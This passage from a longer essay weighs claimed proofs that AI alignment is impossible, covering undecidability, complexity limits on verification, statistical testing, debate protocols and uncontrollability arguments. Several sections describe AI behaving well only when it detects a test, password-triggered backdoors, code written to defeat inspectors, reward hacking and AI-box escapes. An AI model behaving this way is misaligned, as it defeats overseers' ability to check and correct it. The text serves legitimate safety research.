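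The proof again uses the halting problem. For any machine M, we can write a description of a run of M from its first step until it stops, laid out as a grid of times and memory cells. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when M halts, so the statement "nothing fits this description" is true in every finite structure exactly when M runs forever. If a procedure could list every statement that is true in all finite structures, it would eventually confirm, for each machine that runs forever, that it does. We can already confirm that a machine halts by running it until it stops, so running both procedures side by side would solve the halting problem.

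Gumbau Mezquita agrees that people can in principle check any one finite machine, though the check may be infeasible in practice. But Gumbau Mezquita claims that nobody can certify safety across all possible finite machines, and that advanced AI needs this stronger certificate because it may rewrite itself into any of them.

Trakhtenbrot's theorem, like Turing's, rules out a procedure that works in every case, but some facts about all finite machines are still easy to prove. For example, a program with no command for sending messages will send none, however much memory the machine has. A designer can also limit which changes a system may make to itself, so that only the machines it could become need checking.

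The argument about self-modification concerns an update rule that turns each version of a program into the next. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that what the new version does depends only on what the old one did, that the rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and that a program that never produces anything is unsafe both before and after the update. Gumbau Mezquita proves from these assumptions that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether an update leaves its safety status unchanged. This follows from Rice's theorem, because keeping the same status is a property that some programs have and others lack.

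Gumbau Mezquita then draws a much stronger conclusion, that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe after its next update. This doesn't follow, as an example in the paper shows. In that example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the update rule changes each program so that it answers at most one input. No program is safe after the update, so anyone who knows that a program is safe now also knows that it won't be safe afterwards. The general question is undecidable only because answering it requires finding out whether the program was safe to begin with.

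A weaker claim holds. Suppose the update makes a program run an arbitrary computation before it answers anything, and the program's own output determines which computation. Even if we know that the current version answers everything, no general procedure can determine whether the next version will. This is a good reason not to build systems that update themselves that way.

The paper also concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. But a system can keep changing forever and be provably safe throughout. For example, suppose version n of a program lists up to the first n prime numbers on request and refuses every other request. Each version can do something the previous one couldn't, but none ever gives a number that isn't prime. This remains true even if the same update rule would ruin some other program.

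The example shows that a system can keep changing and remain certified. It doesn't show that a capable system could be certified in this way, because a list of primes is far from superhuman ability. A more ambitious design might let a system rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its actions. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting a system's self-modification can take it outside the theorem, though this limits its self-improvement, but classes only systems capable of open-ended self-modification as truly general. The conflict between "general" and "verifiably safe" is therefore partly a matter of definition, since a system can count as superhuman without being free to rewrite itself in every possible way.

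The same problem affects the claim that having one advanced AI supervise another wouldn't help. Gumbau Mezquita argues that each supervisor would need its own supervisor, in an endless regress. But the proof assumes that every supervisor also modifies itself under a rule that can make it unsafe. People could freeze the supervisor so that it can't modify itself. That would remove the regress, though they would still have to show that the frozen supervisor does its job, which may be very hard.

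So no single procedure can verify safety for every general system, but this doesn't show that safety is unverifiable for each one. Gumbau Mezquita says the results don't imply that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe, and that whether a particular system ever goes wrong is an empirical question.

### What Gödel's theorem adds

Undecidability applies only to infinite families of questions. If we ask whether one particular system is safe, either a program that prints "yes" or a program that prints "no" gives the right answer, though we may not know which one.

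Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 do apply to single cases. They concern formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. If a formal system is consistent and strong enough for basic arithmetic, it can neither prove nor refute some statements, and it can't prove its own consistency. In *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited*, Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) note that some of these statements are about whether a particular computation stops.

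A program could search through all the proofs in a formal system F for a contradiction and do something harmful only if it finds one. If F is consistent, the search never succeeds and the program is safe, but F can't prove that the program is safe, because that would amount to F proving its own consistency. An inspector who accepts only proofs in F could therefore never certify the program.

This example bears on the guarantee claim because it shows that a system can be safe even if its safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. It doesn't show that superhuman systems are like this, and nobody would have a reason to build the program it describes. An inspector could also make the program's safety provable by adding to F the assumption that F is consistent, though the stronger system would still leave some true statements unprovable.

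Gumbau Mezquita presents the inspector's position as a dilemma, in which a verifier must either miss some safe systems or certify some unsafe ones. But a verifier, like a harm-checker, can miss some safe systems and still be useful.

Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* compares Gödel's unprovable statements to the order "Disobey this order", which an AI can neither obey nor disobey without contradiction, and concludes that explicit control of AI is flawed. But the example shows only that nobody can carry out a contradictory order, and people don't need an AI to carry one out.

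A better argument in the same paper uses Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It implies that a consistent formal system can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. If an AI acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and it tries to build a more powerful successor that works the same way, it can't simply prove that all the successor's proofs are trustworthy. This is an obstacle to one way AI systems might improve themselves safely, but the AI might still be able to prove something narrower, for instance that the successor has no access to certain equipment. Haider defines "complete control" as fully predicting an AI's actions and having it obey safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider recommends giving that up and managing risk instead, which suggests that the paper's conclusion is closer to the guarantee claim than to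 the construction claim.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses the work of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave unpredictably. Even if this is right, unpredictable behaviour needn't be dangerous. A beginner can't predict a grandmaster's next move, but can be sure it will be legal and can expect it to be good.

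### Whether the hard cases are typical

Turing's theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that any procedure for deciding whether programs halt fails on some programs, but not that it fails on many, or on any that people would want to run.

In one setting, the hard cases of the halting problem are extremely rare. Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013), in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, studied Turing machines whose tape has a left-hand end but no right-hand one. A head moves one cell at a time, reading and writing symbols, while the machine switches between n states. There are (4(n+1))^(2n) possible programs for each n, or 20,736 when n is 2. Hamkins and Miasnikov found a fast procedure that determines whether a program halts, and it works for a share of these programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

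Somewhat disappointingly, the procedure works because almost all programs run the head off the end of the tape within n steps. When n is large, a randomly chosen program nearly always spends its first steps entering states it hasn't been in before. The rule for a new state is equally likely to send the head left or right, so at first the head moves at random. A head that starts at the left-hand end and moves at random is certain to fall off eventually, and that stops the machine. The procedure therefore runs each program for at most n steps.

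If the tape is endless in both directions, the machine's head can't fall off the end, so the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this dependence on the type of machine unsatisfactory. For two-way tapes, they could guarantee an easy answer only for the roughly 13.5% of programs that contain no instruction to halt. When Bienvenu and colleagues returned to the question in 2015, it was still open whether some procedure can decide halting for almost all programs on two-way tapes.

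The meaning of "almost all programs" also depends on the programming language. In some languages, part of each program can serve as a description of how to run the rest. For any procedure meant to decide halting, we can then write an opening passage that runs the procedure on the whole program and does the opposite of what it predicts. The procedure fails on every program that begins with this passage. These programs may be a tiny share of the programs of each length, but that share doesn't shrink as programs get longer. Hamkins and Miasnikov give an example where halting is easy to decide for almost all programs. If we count every string of characters as a C++ program, almost all programs contain errors that stop them from running.

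In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat a checker, and found the obstacle to be "adversarial rather than typical".

These results are weak evidence about how often a real AI system would be too hard to check, because developers don't pick programs at random. They could choose designs that are easy to analyse, which would make hard cases even rarer. But training selects for performance rather than clarity, and a superhuman system might deliberately write code that defeats its inspectors' checks. In that case, the rarity of such code among random programs would offer little reassurance. The inspectors' best defence would be to reject any code they couldn't understand, though this would also rule out some useful systems.

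### How far to move each claim

The universal-checker claim should get a probability close to 100% if it covers idealised programs with unlimited memory, because it is a theorem for those programs. For real machines, a perfect checker is possible in principle if it has far more memory than the systems it checks, and the dispute is then about the computing resources it would need. The forecaster in the earlier example kept 5 of her 100 cases for doubts of this sort, which seems reasonable.

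The probability of the guarantee claim should rise slightly at most. Gödel's theorem shows that some safe programs can't be proved safe in a given formal system, and Rice's theorem means that inspectors can't rely on a single method to check every program. Someone who had been counting on such a method should be more pessimistic. But the guarantee claim is about all superhuman systems, and these results don't rule out one that its builders designed to be checked.

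A forecaster who gave the construction claim 10% before reading these proofs should still give it 10%. Turing's, Rice's and Gödel's theorems would be just as true if safe superhuman systems were easy to build, so their truth is no evidence that building one is impossible. People with unlimited time would need to recognise only one safe system, which they could do with a checker that rejects most other safe systems.

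The probability of the existence claim shouldn't change either, because a limit on what inspectors can decide about programs doesn't stop one of those programs from being safe. The deadline claim depends on how long a checkable design would take to develop and whether competitors would wait for it, and the halting problem affects neither.

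## Checking the arguments from computing cost and finite testing

A perfect checker is possible in principle for real machines, because they are finite. Someone who thinks alignment is impossible can reply that the check would take longer than a human lifetime.

Suppose a chemical plant has a set of on/off switches, and engineers want to know whether any combination of them opens a dangerous valve. Each extra switch doubles the number of combinations, so the work of checking them all grows exponentially. A computer that checks a billion combinations a second would take about one second for 30 switches, 37 years for 60, and 40 trillion years for 100. If the work grew with the square of the number of switches, a kind of polynomial growth, 100 switches would take only 10,000 steps.

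### How computer scientists grade problems

There may be a quicker method than trying everything, so complexity theorists study how the work grows under the best possible method. They call a method fast if its running time grows polynomially with the size of the input.

A problem is in the class NP if anyone with the right evidence can quickly check a "yes" answer. "Does some combination open the valve?" is in NP because someone with the right combination can trace it through the wiring. The question is also NP-hard, which means a fast method for it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete.

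Safety engineers want to know the reverse, whether the valve stays shut in every combination, and this question is coNP-complete. One bad combination quickly shows that a plant is unsafe, but nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that a plant is safe. Nor has anyone found a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete problem. Most computer scientists doubt that one exists, but that question, known as P vs NP, is still open.

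PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE-hard problems are at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. One example is deciding whether an operator can keep the valve shut when an opponent sets every second switch. EXPSPACE allows an exponential amount of memory, and its hardest problems provably have no fast method, whether or not P equals NP.

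Complexity labels such as NP-hard describe only a problem's worst cases, so many of its other cases can still be easy, and brute force can solve small ones.

### What the theorems say about neural networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studies networks made of ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A node is active in the first case and inactive in the second. Once we fix which nodes are active, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, and standard methods can check it quickly. But n nodes have 2^n combinations of active and inactive. *Reluplex* proves that verifying even simple properties of these networks, such as whether an output stays below a limit for a given range of inputs, is NP-complete.

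They also showed that the worst case needn't occur. In one of their examples, a network with two hidden nodes always outputs its input unchanged. One node handles positive inputs and the other handles negative ones, so they are never active together and a checker can ignore that combination. Their algorithm uses shortcuts like this. They ran it on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU nodes and so about 2 × 10^90 possible combinations. They still proved several properties, for example that the networks always output "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the method to convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

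This result is encouraging, but a network with 300 nodes is tiny compared with a modern language model. The aircraft properties were also easy to write as inequalities about distances and angles, and nobody knows how to write "causes no catastrophe" that way.

Language models use a different design, the transformer. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) analyses a simplified version in which each position in a text attends to exactly one other position. It proves that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete. If "accept" means "do something forbidden", whether the transformer accepts any input is a basic safety question.

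The proof uses the fact that a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with its size. That is about 4 billion when N is 5 and a 309-digit number when N is 10. The shortest input that triggers the forbidden behaviour can be about that long, so the theorem needs inputs of unlimited length. A deployed model reads perhaps a million tokens (words or parts of words). With that cap, any bad input is short enough to write down and check by running the model on it, which puts the question back in NP. Testing every input is still infeasible, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10^5,000,000 inputs of that length.

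### A claimed contradiction

Jasper Yao's *The Alignment Trap* uses coNP-completeness to argue that nobody can check whether a capable AI is safe. Yao assumes that the AI can compute any yes-or-no function of m bits of input. Then, for any logical formula with m variables, some possible AI acts safely on the inputs that make the formula true and unsafely on the rest. This AI is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for every input, and deciding that is coNP-complete.

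The argument is sound for perfect safety. Yao says that it also covers realistic standards, because society would tolerate at most one failure in a billion from a very capable system. But the proof works only for tolerances below 2^-m, where m is the number of bits in the AI's input. An AI that fails on just one possible input has a failure rate of 2^-m. One in a billion is below 2^-m only if m is 29 or less, so the theorem doesn't cover this standard for AIs with longer inputs. An AI with 29 bits of input has about 537 million possible inputs, and a computer that tests a billion a second would finish them in about half a second.

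Yao's further theorem is meant to extend results about perfect safety to every tolerance. Its proof treats the systems that meet a loose standard as a subset of those that meet a stricter one, when the reverse is true.

*The Alignment Trap* also describes an AI with a secret key that makes it cause a catastrophe on about half of all inputs, and claims that finding a bad input would require breaking the cryptography. But a tester who tried ten random inputs would have a 99.9% chance of finding a bad one. A backdoor triggered only by one secret password would be a much better example, since random tests would almost certainly miss it.

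Yao also argues that safe systems take up zero volume among all possible settings of a network, so a random search would never find one. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%. Yao concludes that training would miss the safe settings too, but this relies on an axiom that typical training paths avoid such thin sets. Training is directed, so it can reach a set with zero volume, just as a marble released in a bowl settles at the lowest point, which has zero area.

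Yao's central claim is that making AI safe through machine learning is a "logical contradiction":

1. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour.
2. A safe AI must follow rules that nobody can list in full.
3. To teach a model a rule, people must supply comprehensive examples that define the rule's boundaries.
4. To supply those examples, they would need to know the whole rule already, which the first step says they don't.

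The third step of this argument is wrong, because people can judge examples one at a time without knowing the whole rule, and models can generalise from an incomplete set of examples. The same reasoning applied to translation would imply that no model could learn to translate French into English well, since nobody can list all the rules for doing so, but models already do this every day.

A weaker version of the argument holds. A model that learns from incomplete examples may go wrong in unusual cases, and that matters more when the result is a catastrophe than when it is a clumsy translation. Yao also points out that real examples of rare disasters are scarce. But developers can invent disasters for training, much as pilots practise engine failures in simulators. How well a model trained this way would cope with a real disaster is an empirical question. Yao concludes only that "perfect"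 safety through machine learning is impossible, and the paper lists new kinds of systems that are safe by construction among the ways forward.

### Sound, complete and fast

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable over an open-ended range of inputs. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time.

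The first part of the argument is that a sound and complete verifier can't be fast. For ordinary networks, this follows from a result by Katz and colleagues if P and NP differ. For systems that can run any program, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that today's language models aren't such systems, because they have finite precision and a fixed limit on how much they can read.

The second part is that a sound and fast verifier can't be complete, because it can test only finitely many inputs. Agarwal gives the example of a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and answers "1" if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 differ only on inputs between those values, so a verifier that tested only 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 couldn't tell them apart.

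However, a verifier that knew the standard could tell the two systems apart at once by testing 0.05. It could also read the threshold directly. Agarwal's proof covers only verifiers that ask questions and never look at the system's parameters. Agarwal is also wrong to say that this barrier would remain even if P equalled NP, because a verifier could then check an ordinary network quickly by reading its weights. The example is still a fair warning about real AI systems, because nobody knows which questions to ask them and their parameters are very hard to interpret.

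Agarwal shows that a verifier can have any two of three properties: soundness, completeness and speed. A sound and complete verifier may take exponentially long, while a complete and fast one can approve everything. As in the earlier reply to Gumbau Mezquita, developers can manage with a verifier that is sound and fast but rejects some good designs.

Engineers already handle other hard problems by choosing designs that are easy to check. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, checking whether a system obeys rules about the order of events, such as "the door never opens before the lift stops", is PSPACE-complete. Engineers have still checked hardware and software against such rules for decades, because they can choose the design.

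Yao replies that worst cases matter more for advanced AI, because a capable system with bad goals would search for the cases its checkers had missed. The best defence, as with code written to defeat its inspectors, is to reject any design that people don't understand. But nobody has produced a superhuman design that is easy to check, and we don't know how long it would take to produce one.

Filtering a model's inputs and outputs doesn't avoid the problem of limited computing power either. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites work by Ball and colleagues, who constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

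Complexity theory can also show which alignment targets are achievable. Aligning AI with all human values at once is intractable even under favourable conditions. When the number of possible situations is very large, agents with limited computing power will inevitably do some reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what people wanted. But the same kind of analysis gives provable guarantees for corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. These guarantees hold even when the AI sees only part of its surroundings, and they explicitly limit the chance of failure from imperfect learning and planning. A system could therefore be safe enough to use without sharing every human value.

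### How much a clean record proves

Testing can bound how often an AI fails without any analysis of how it works. Suppose the AI fails with probability p each time it is used, and we run n independent tests under the same conditions. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If we see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, we would see no failures less than 5% of the time. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 0.3%.

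The number of tests needed rises quickly as the target gets stricter.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second | Time for day-long tests on a million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 seconds | 1 day |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 35 days | 8 years |
| 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion | 10 years | 800 years |

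A single failure would raise the 3 in the formula to about 4.7. So to show that an AI fails at most once in a billion uses, testers need about 3 billion tests with no failures, or about 4.7 billion with one failure. Running that many tests is feasible when each one is a quick decision, but very hard when each is a long project.

Even this target may be too lenient. Yao calculates that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions would fail about every 11.6 days. The standard set earlier was a risk of catastrophe below 1% over a system's working life. If the system will be used N times, each use can carry a risk of at most 0.01/N, so testers would need about 300N tests without a failure, or 300 times as many tests as there will ever be uses. Testing alone can't show that a widely used system meets that standard.

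The formula leaves out everything else we know about the system. An engineer who has good independent reasons to think a design is safe needs fewer tests to be confident in it. The formula also assumes that testers recognise every failure, but they may miss some if the system's work is too hard for them to judge.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the tests resemble real use. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that alignment researchers have to show what a system can't be made to do, including under conditions that no evaluation covered. It adds that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

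### When the system can recognise a test

A system might behave well only when it appears to be in a test. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a theorem about this possibility. The theorem assumes that evaluators observe behaviour in only finitely many situations, that a system's behaviour can depend on clues about whether it is in a test, and that two systems can behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test of behaviour in the tested situations can tell the two systems apart.

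The theorem depends almost entirely on the last assumption, and Santos-Grueiro presents it as conditional rather than universal. It shows that a system can behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, but not how often this happens.

In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an agent has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails line the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in real use. One possible agent takes the safe path when it sees guardrails and a shortcut through the lava when it doesn't. It would pass all 1,000 tests, and the 3/n formula would put its failure rate below 0.3%, yet it would take the shortcut in about half of real layouts. More tests with guardrails wouldn't reveal the problem, because the agent would pass those too.

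Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave this way. The model complied perfectly when prompts openly signalled an evaluation, but not when they only implied one. The experiment shows that someone can deliberately produce such a model with ordinary training methods, but not how likely those methods are to produce one by accident.

Making tests more realistic reduces the problem. Santos-Grueiro shows that the difference between a system's behaviour in tests and in use can be at most √(2I), where I measures how much information the available clues carry about whether the system is being tested. I ranges from 0, if the clues carry no information, to about 0.69, if they identify the test with certainty. The bound guarantees a difference below one in a billion only if I is under 5 × 10^-19, which no tester could promise.

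Testers can also look inside the system. The checker for the aircraft networks used their weights as well as their answers, so its proofs covered infinitely many possible inputs, which no number of tests could have done. Researchers can't yet do the same for large language models. Santos-Grueiro agrees that verification needs evidence beyond behaviour, but says that showing particular internal features correspond to reliable alignment is still an open problem. If researchers find a way to show this, the theorem about behavioural tests will no longer apply.

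### Weak judges and strong provers

People might not have to do all the checking themselves. An interactive proof lets a weak judge question a stronger prover whom she doesn't trust. Suppose a colour-blind judge holds a red sock and a green sock that look the same to her, and a prover claims that the colours differ. She hides the socks behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether she swapped them. A prover who can see the colours will always know, but if the socks were the same colour, the prover would have to guess and would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row.

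In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs work for every problem in PSPACE. A judge with only polynomial time can check the answers of a sufficiently powerful prover, with a tiny chance of error. So even if a problem is PSPACE-hard, people might still be able to check a superhuman system's answer to it.

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, uses two AI systems that argue in front of a human judge. Suppose they disagree about the result of a trillion-step computation. The judge asks each system for the state at the halfway point. If they agree there, the dispute is about the second half, and if not, it is about the first. After 40 rounds of halving, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check herself.

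For debate to work, at least one debater must be honest and able to do the whole computation, and the question must break down into steps that the judge can assess correctly. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras relaxed the demand on the honest debater with protocols that let it win using polynomial computation, even against an opponent that can use exponentially more. In 2025 they addressed arguments so complicated that finding the flaw would be intractable, but their solution requires that small errors in the intermediate answers don't change the final one.

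Debate reduces the judge's work more than the debaters'. If the question is whether any input makes an AI cause harm, a debater who says "yes" only has to name one such input, and the judge can check what the AI does with it. But if a harmful input exists and neither debater can find it, the judge won't learn about it.

### What this means for the five claims

The universal-checker claim becomes more probable if the checker must also be fast. If the forecaster in the earlier example counts only checkers that finish in a reasonable time, and she is confident that P and NP differ, she can give up most of the 5 cases she kept in reserve.

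These arguments support the guarantee claim less than we might expect. Tests alone almost certainly can't certify a superhuman system to the required standard. But under the claim, inspectors have unlimited time, so the amount of computing would matter only if the check needed more memory than anyone could ever build.

The construction claim also allows unlimited time, so a forecaster who gave it 10% can keep that figure. She should raise it if she comes to think that people will never understand how a superhuman system works internally, because they would then have to rely on behaviour to know which system was safe to run. The existence claim is again unaffected.

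These arguments support the deadline claim most, because checking takes time that competitors may not spend. A company that ran 3 billion day-long tests, divided among a million copies of its AI, would finish about eight years after a rival that skipped them.

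## Checking the arguments that a superhuman system cannot be controlled

The limits on checking programs hardly affected the construction and existence claims. Other arguments are meant to prove those claims directly, by showing that people can't control something far more capable than themselves, or that no such system could stay safe. If one of these arguments were sound, the forecaster's 10% for the construction claim would be far too low.

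### Control against safety

Yampolskiy asks how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. He distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger says "Please stop the car!"

- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
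- Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It drives to the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

His argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. All control over an AI is of one of these four kinds.
2. Explicit control can't be complete, because no AI can obey the order "Disobey!"
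3. Delegated control puts the AI in charge, so people have no control and may not be safe.
4. Implicit and aligned control are compromises between explicit and delegated control, and guarantee neither control nor safety.
5. So no kind of control provides both control and safety with certainty.
6. When human survival is at stake, anything short of certainty is not enough.
7. So the control problem can't be solved.

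Premise 2 is true but harmless because, as with Haider's similar order, people don't need an AI that can carry it out.

To support premise 3, Yampolskiy objects to Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished we were. He argues that such an AI would serve our improved successors rather than us, and that they might let humanity die out because they decided it was wrong to have children. He also claims that an ideal adviser must have different values from ours, because one with the same values wouldn't be very useful. But a doctor can want exactly what her patient wants and still be useful, because she knows more about medicine.

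Premise 6 is the weakest, because an AI can be safe enough to use without being certain to be safe. Yampolskiy himself describes trading some capability for some control, and says the resulting system could be very beneficial with only limited risk. If "limited" means below 1%, that system would meet the earlier standard for a solution.

Without premise 6, premise 4 would have to show that every compromise is too dangerous. In reply to a summary of the paper by von Wendt and Ellen, one reader complained that the argument deals with two extremes and gives no reason why everything between them would fail.

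Yampolskiy also argues that an AI is unsafe if malicious users can control it, and that if they can't, the rest of us have lost control of it too. But an AI can refuse harmful orders and still obey others, just as a self-driving car can refuse to drive into a crowd and still take people to work.

He also collects impossibility results from other fields and says that a solution to the control problem would imply several of them are wrong. One comes from W. Ross Ashby, who studied how machines and animals regulate themselves. Ashby pointed out that a regulator that only corrects errors can't be perfect, because if it kept the error at zero it would receive no information about what to correct. A thermostat, for example, can't turn the heating on until the room has cooled a little, but the room stays comfortable anyway. An AI that people controlled well but imperfectly wouldn't contradict Ashby's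 result.

### Who has to prove what

Yampolskiy complains that nobody has shown the control problem to be solvable. Von Wendt and Ellen put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that it is solvable, and say that the proof would ideally include a working method.

That is a sensible rule for a company that wants to switch on a superhuman system, because a mistake could kill everyone, but it isn't a rule for setting a credence. A court acquits a defendant if the prosecution can't prove its case, but someone betting on whether she did it should consider all the evidence and needn't presume she is innocent.

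The lack of a solution is evidence that alignment is unsolvable only to the extent that we would expect to have a solution by now if one were possible. Suppose a forecaster starts at 10% for the construction claim and thinks that, if alignment is solvable, there was a 5% chance that somebody would have shown this already. Her new probability is 10 / (10 + 90 × 0.95), or about 10.5%. Yampolskiy quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who also thinks that early failures are weak evidence of how hard a problem is, unless they lead to a proof of impossibility.

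The pessimists haven't proved their case either. Yampolskiy found no proofs or rigorous arguments from earlier writers who called AI uncontrollable. Von Wendt and Ellen's claim that "no such design is possible" covers every design anyone could ever think of, so it needs a proof if a claim that the problem is solvable needs one.

### Uncontrollable by definition

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that people could not control a superintelligence in any possible world. The argument has ten steps, which reduce to five:

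1. A superintelligent AI is, by definition, more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligent AI can do is at least as intelligent as it is.
3. If people solved the control problem, at least one human would limit what such an AI can do.
4. That human would be at least as intelligent as the AI, which contradicts premise 1.
5. So people can't solve the control problem.

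Premise 2 is the weakest. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* has no brain, yet it infects ants and makes them climb and bite onto a leaf, where it grows out of their bodies and spreads to other ants. Rudnick discusses this example and replies that premise 2 covers only superintelligences. Perhaps only an equal can impose limits above some threshold of intelligence. But Rudnick admits that nobody knows why superintelligences would differ in this way.

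Rudnick offers two reasons to believe it anyway. In two experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and talked to a gatekeeper who would earn $10 for keeping him there. Both gatekeepers let him out. These results are a good reason not to rely on a human guard, but they are not evidence about an AI that does not have the goal of escaping.

The other reason is an analogy with chess. Nobody can beat the program AlphaZero in a fair game, and Rudnick thinks that controlling a superintelligence would be like playing chess against it with the whole world as the board. But chess players start with equal forces and opposite aims, whereas the developers of an AI choose its starting position and try to choose its aims. Rudnick accepts that a person might beat AlphaZero by using a stronger computer, or by taking days over each move while AlphaZero had minutes, and calls these "cheats". Rudnick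 also says that the only rules in the real world are the laws of physics, which means developers would be free to use cheats like these.

We can't defend premise 2 by definition alone. If we defined a superintelligence as something that nobody less intelligent can limit, the premise would be true, but we would still have to find out whether a machine that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task fits that definition.

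Rudnick also concedes two exceptions. People could give an AI a goal before it becomes superintelligent, and it might keep that goal because changing it would look bad by its current values. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom compare this to Gandhi, who wouldn't have pressed a button that made him want to kill people. A superintelligence might also agree to our limits.

To deal with these cases, Rudnick changes premise 2 so that it covers only "significant" limits, which must come from our intervention and last as long as the AI does. An AI's goal might not last, since a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory, and the AI could withdraw its consent at any time. But to show that control is logically impossible, Rudnick would have to show that the goal can't last. There is no contradiction in an AI that keeps its original goal until somebody switches it off. Rudnick's examples show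 only that we couldn't be sure in advance that the goal would last, which supports the guarantee claim rather than the construction claim.

### Whether safety needs prediction

Unpredictability is another common reason for pessimism. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, Arvan (2025) calls alignment a buzzword rather than a feasible safety goal. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in more detail that aligning an AI requires first predicting what it will do, and that such predictions may be impossible for very intelligent systems.

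The obvious objection is that we often know how something will turn out without knowing the steps, as with the grandmaster's moves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose makers knew it would try to win but couldn't predict its moves. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) warns that nobody can anticipate every situation an AI with general intelligence might meet. But bridge engineers don't anticipate every combination of lorries that will cross a bridge either. They work out how much weight it can bear and post that limit.

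Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that safety doesn't require predicting every action. They ask only for a prediction that the results will fall within some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. But they point out that we need some way of knowing what an AI is trying to do, and they consider three:

- We could infer its goals from its behaviour, as we infer that rabbits like carrots because they eat them. But we would have to know how it behaves first.
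- We could rely on the goals we trained it to have. But a robot trained to find a red square in a maze might have learned to like red, and might paint the floor red as soon as it got hold of some paint.
- We could write the goals directly into the system. They accept that this would work, but call it "a technological fantasy", since developers train today's most promising systems rather than writing goals into them.

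Kuhn's shorter version, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, adds that we can find out what a chess program has learned by running it, but that we can't safely test a possibly dangerous AI this way. This is a serious problem because people have to recognise a safe superhuman system before they run it. They might do so by examining weaker systems or by learning to read a system's goals from its internal workings. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would count either as a way of predicting behaviour, so the dispute is about whether any such method can work.

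They argue that none can:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. A method for predicting whether an AI is safe has to be simpler than the AI.
3. A sufficiently intelligent AI can use any method that is simpler than itself.
4. So if there were such a method, the AI could use it to predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation about doing harm.
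5. This contradicts premise 1, so there is no such method.

The weakest part is the demand for certainty in step 4. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that people often predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, one of them can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking about it much. They accept that their argument doesn't apply to predictions that are only probable. So it wouldn't apply to a method that put the risk of catastrophe below 1%.

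A prediction can be certain without revealing how a deliberation will end. A woman locked in her house for the evening can be sure that she won't go to the cinema but still be undecided about whether to read or cook. Similarly, an AI could know that a filter will block certain actions and still have to think about which of the others to take. This would require a filter that the AI couldn't get around, but premise 1 gives no reason to think that building one is impossible.

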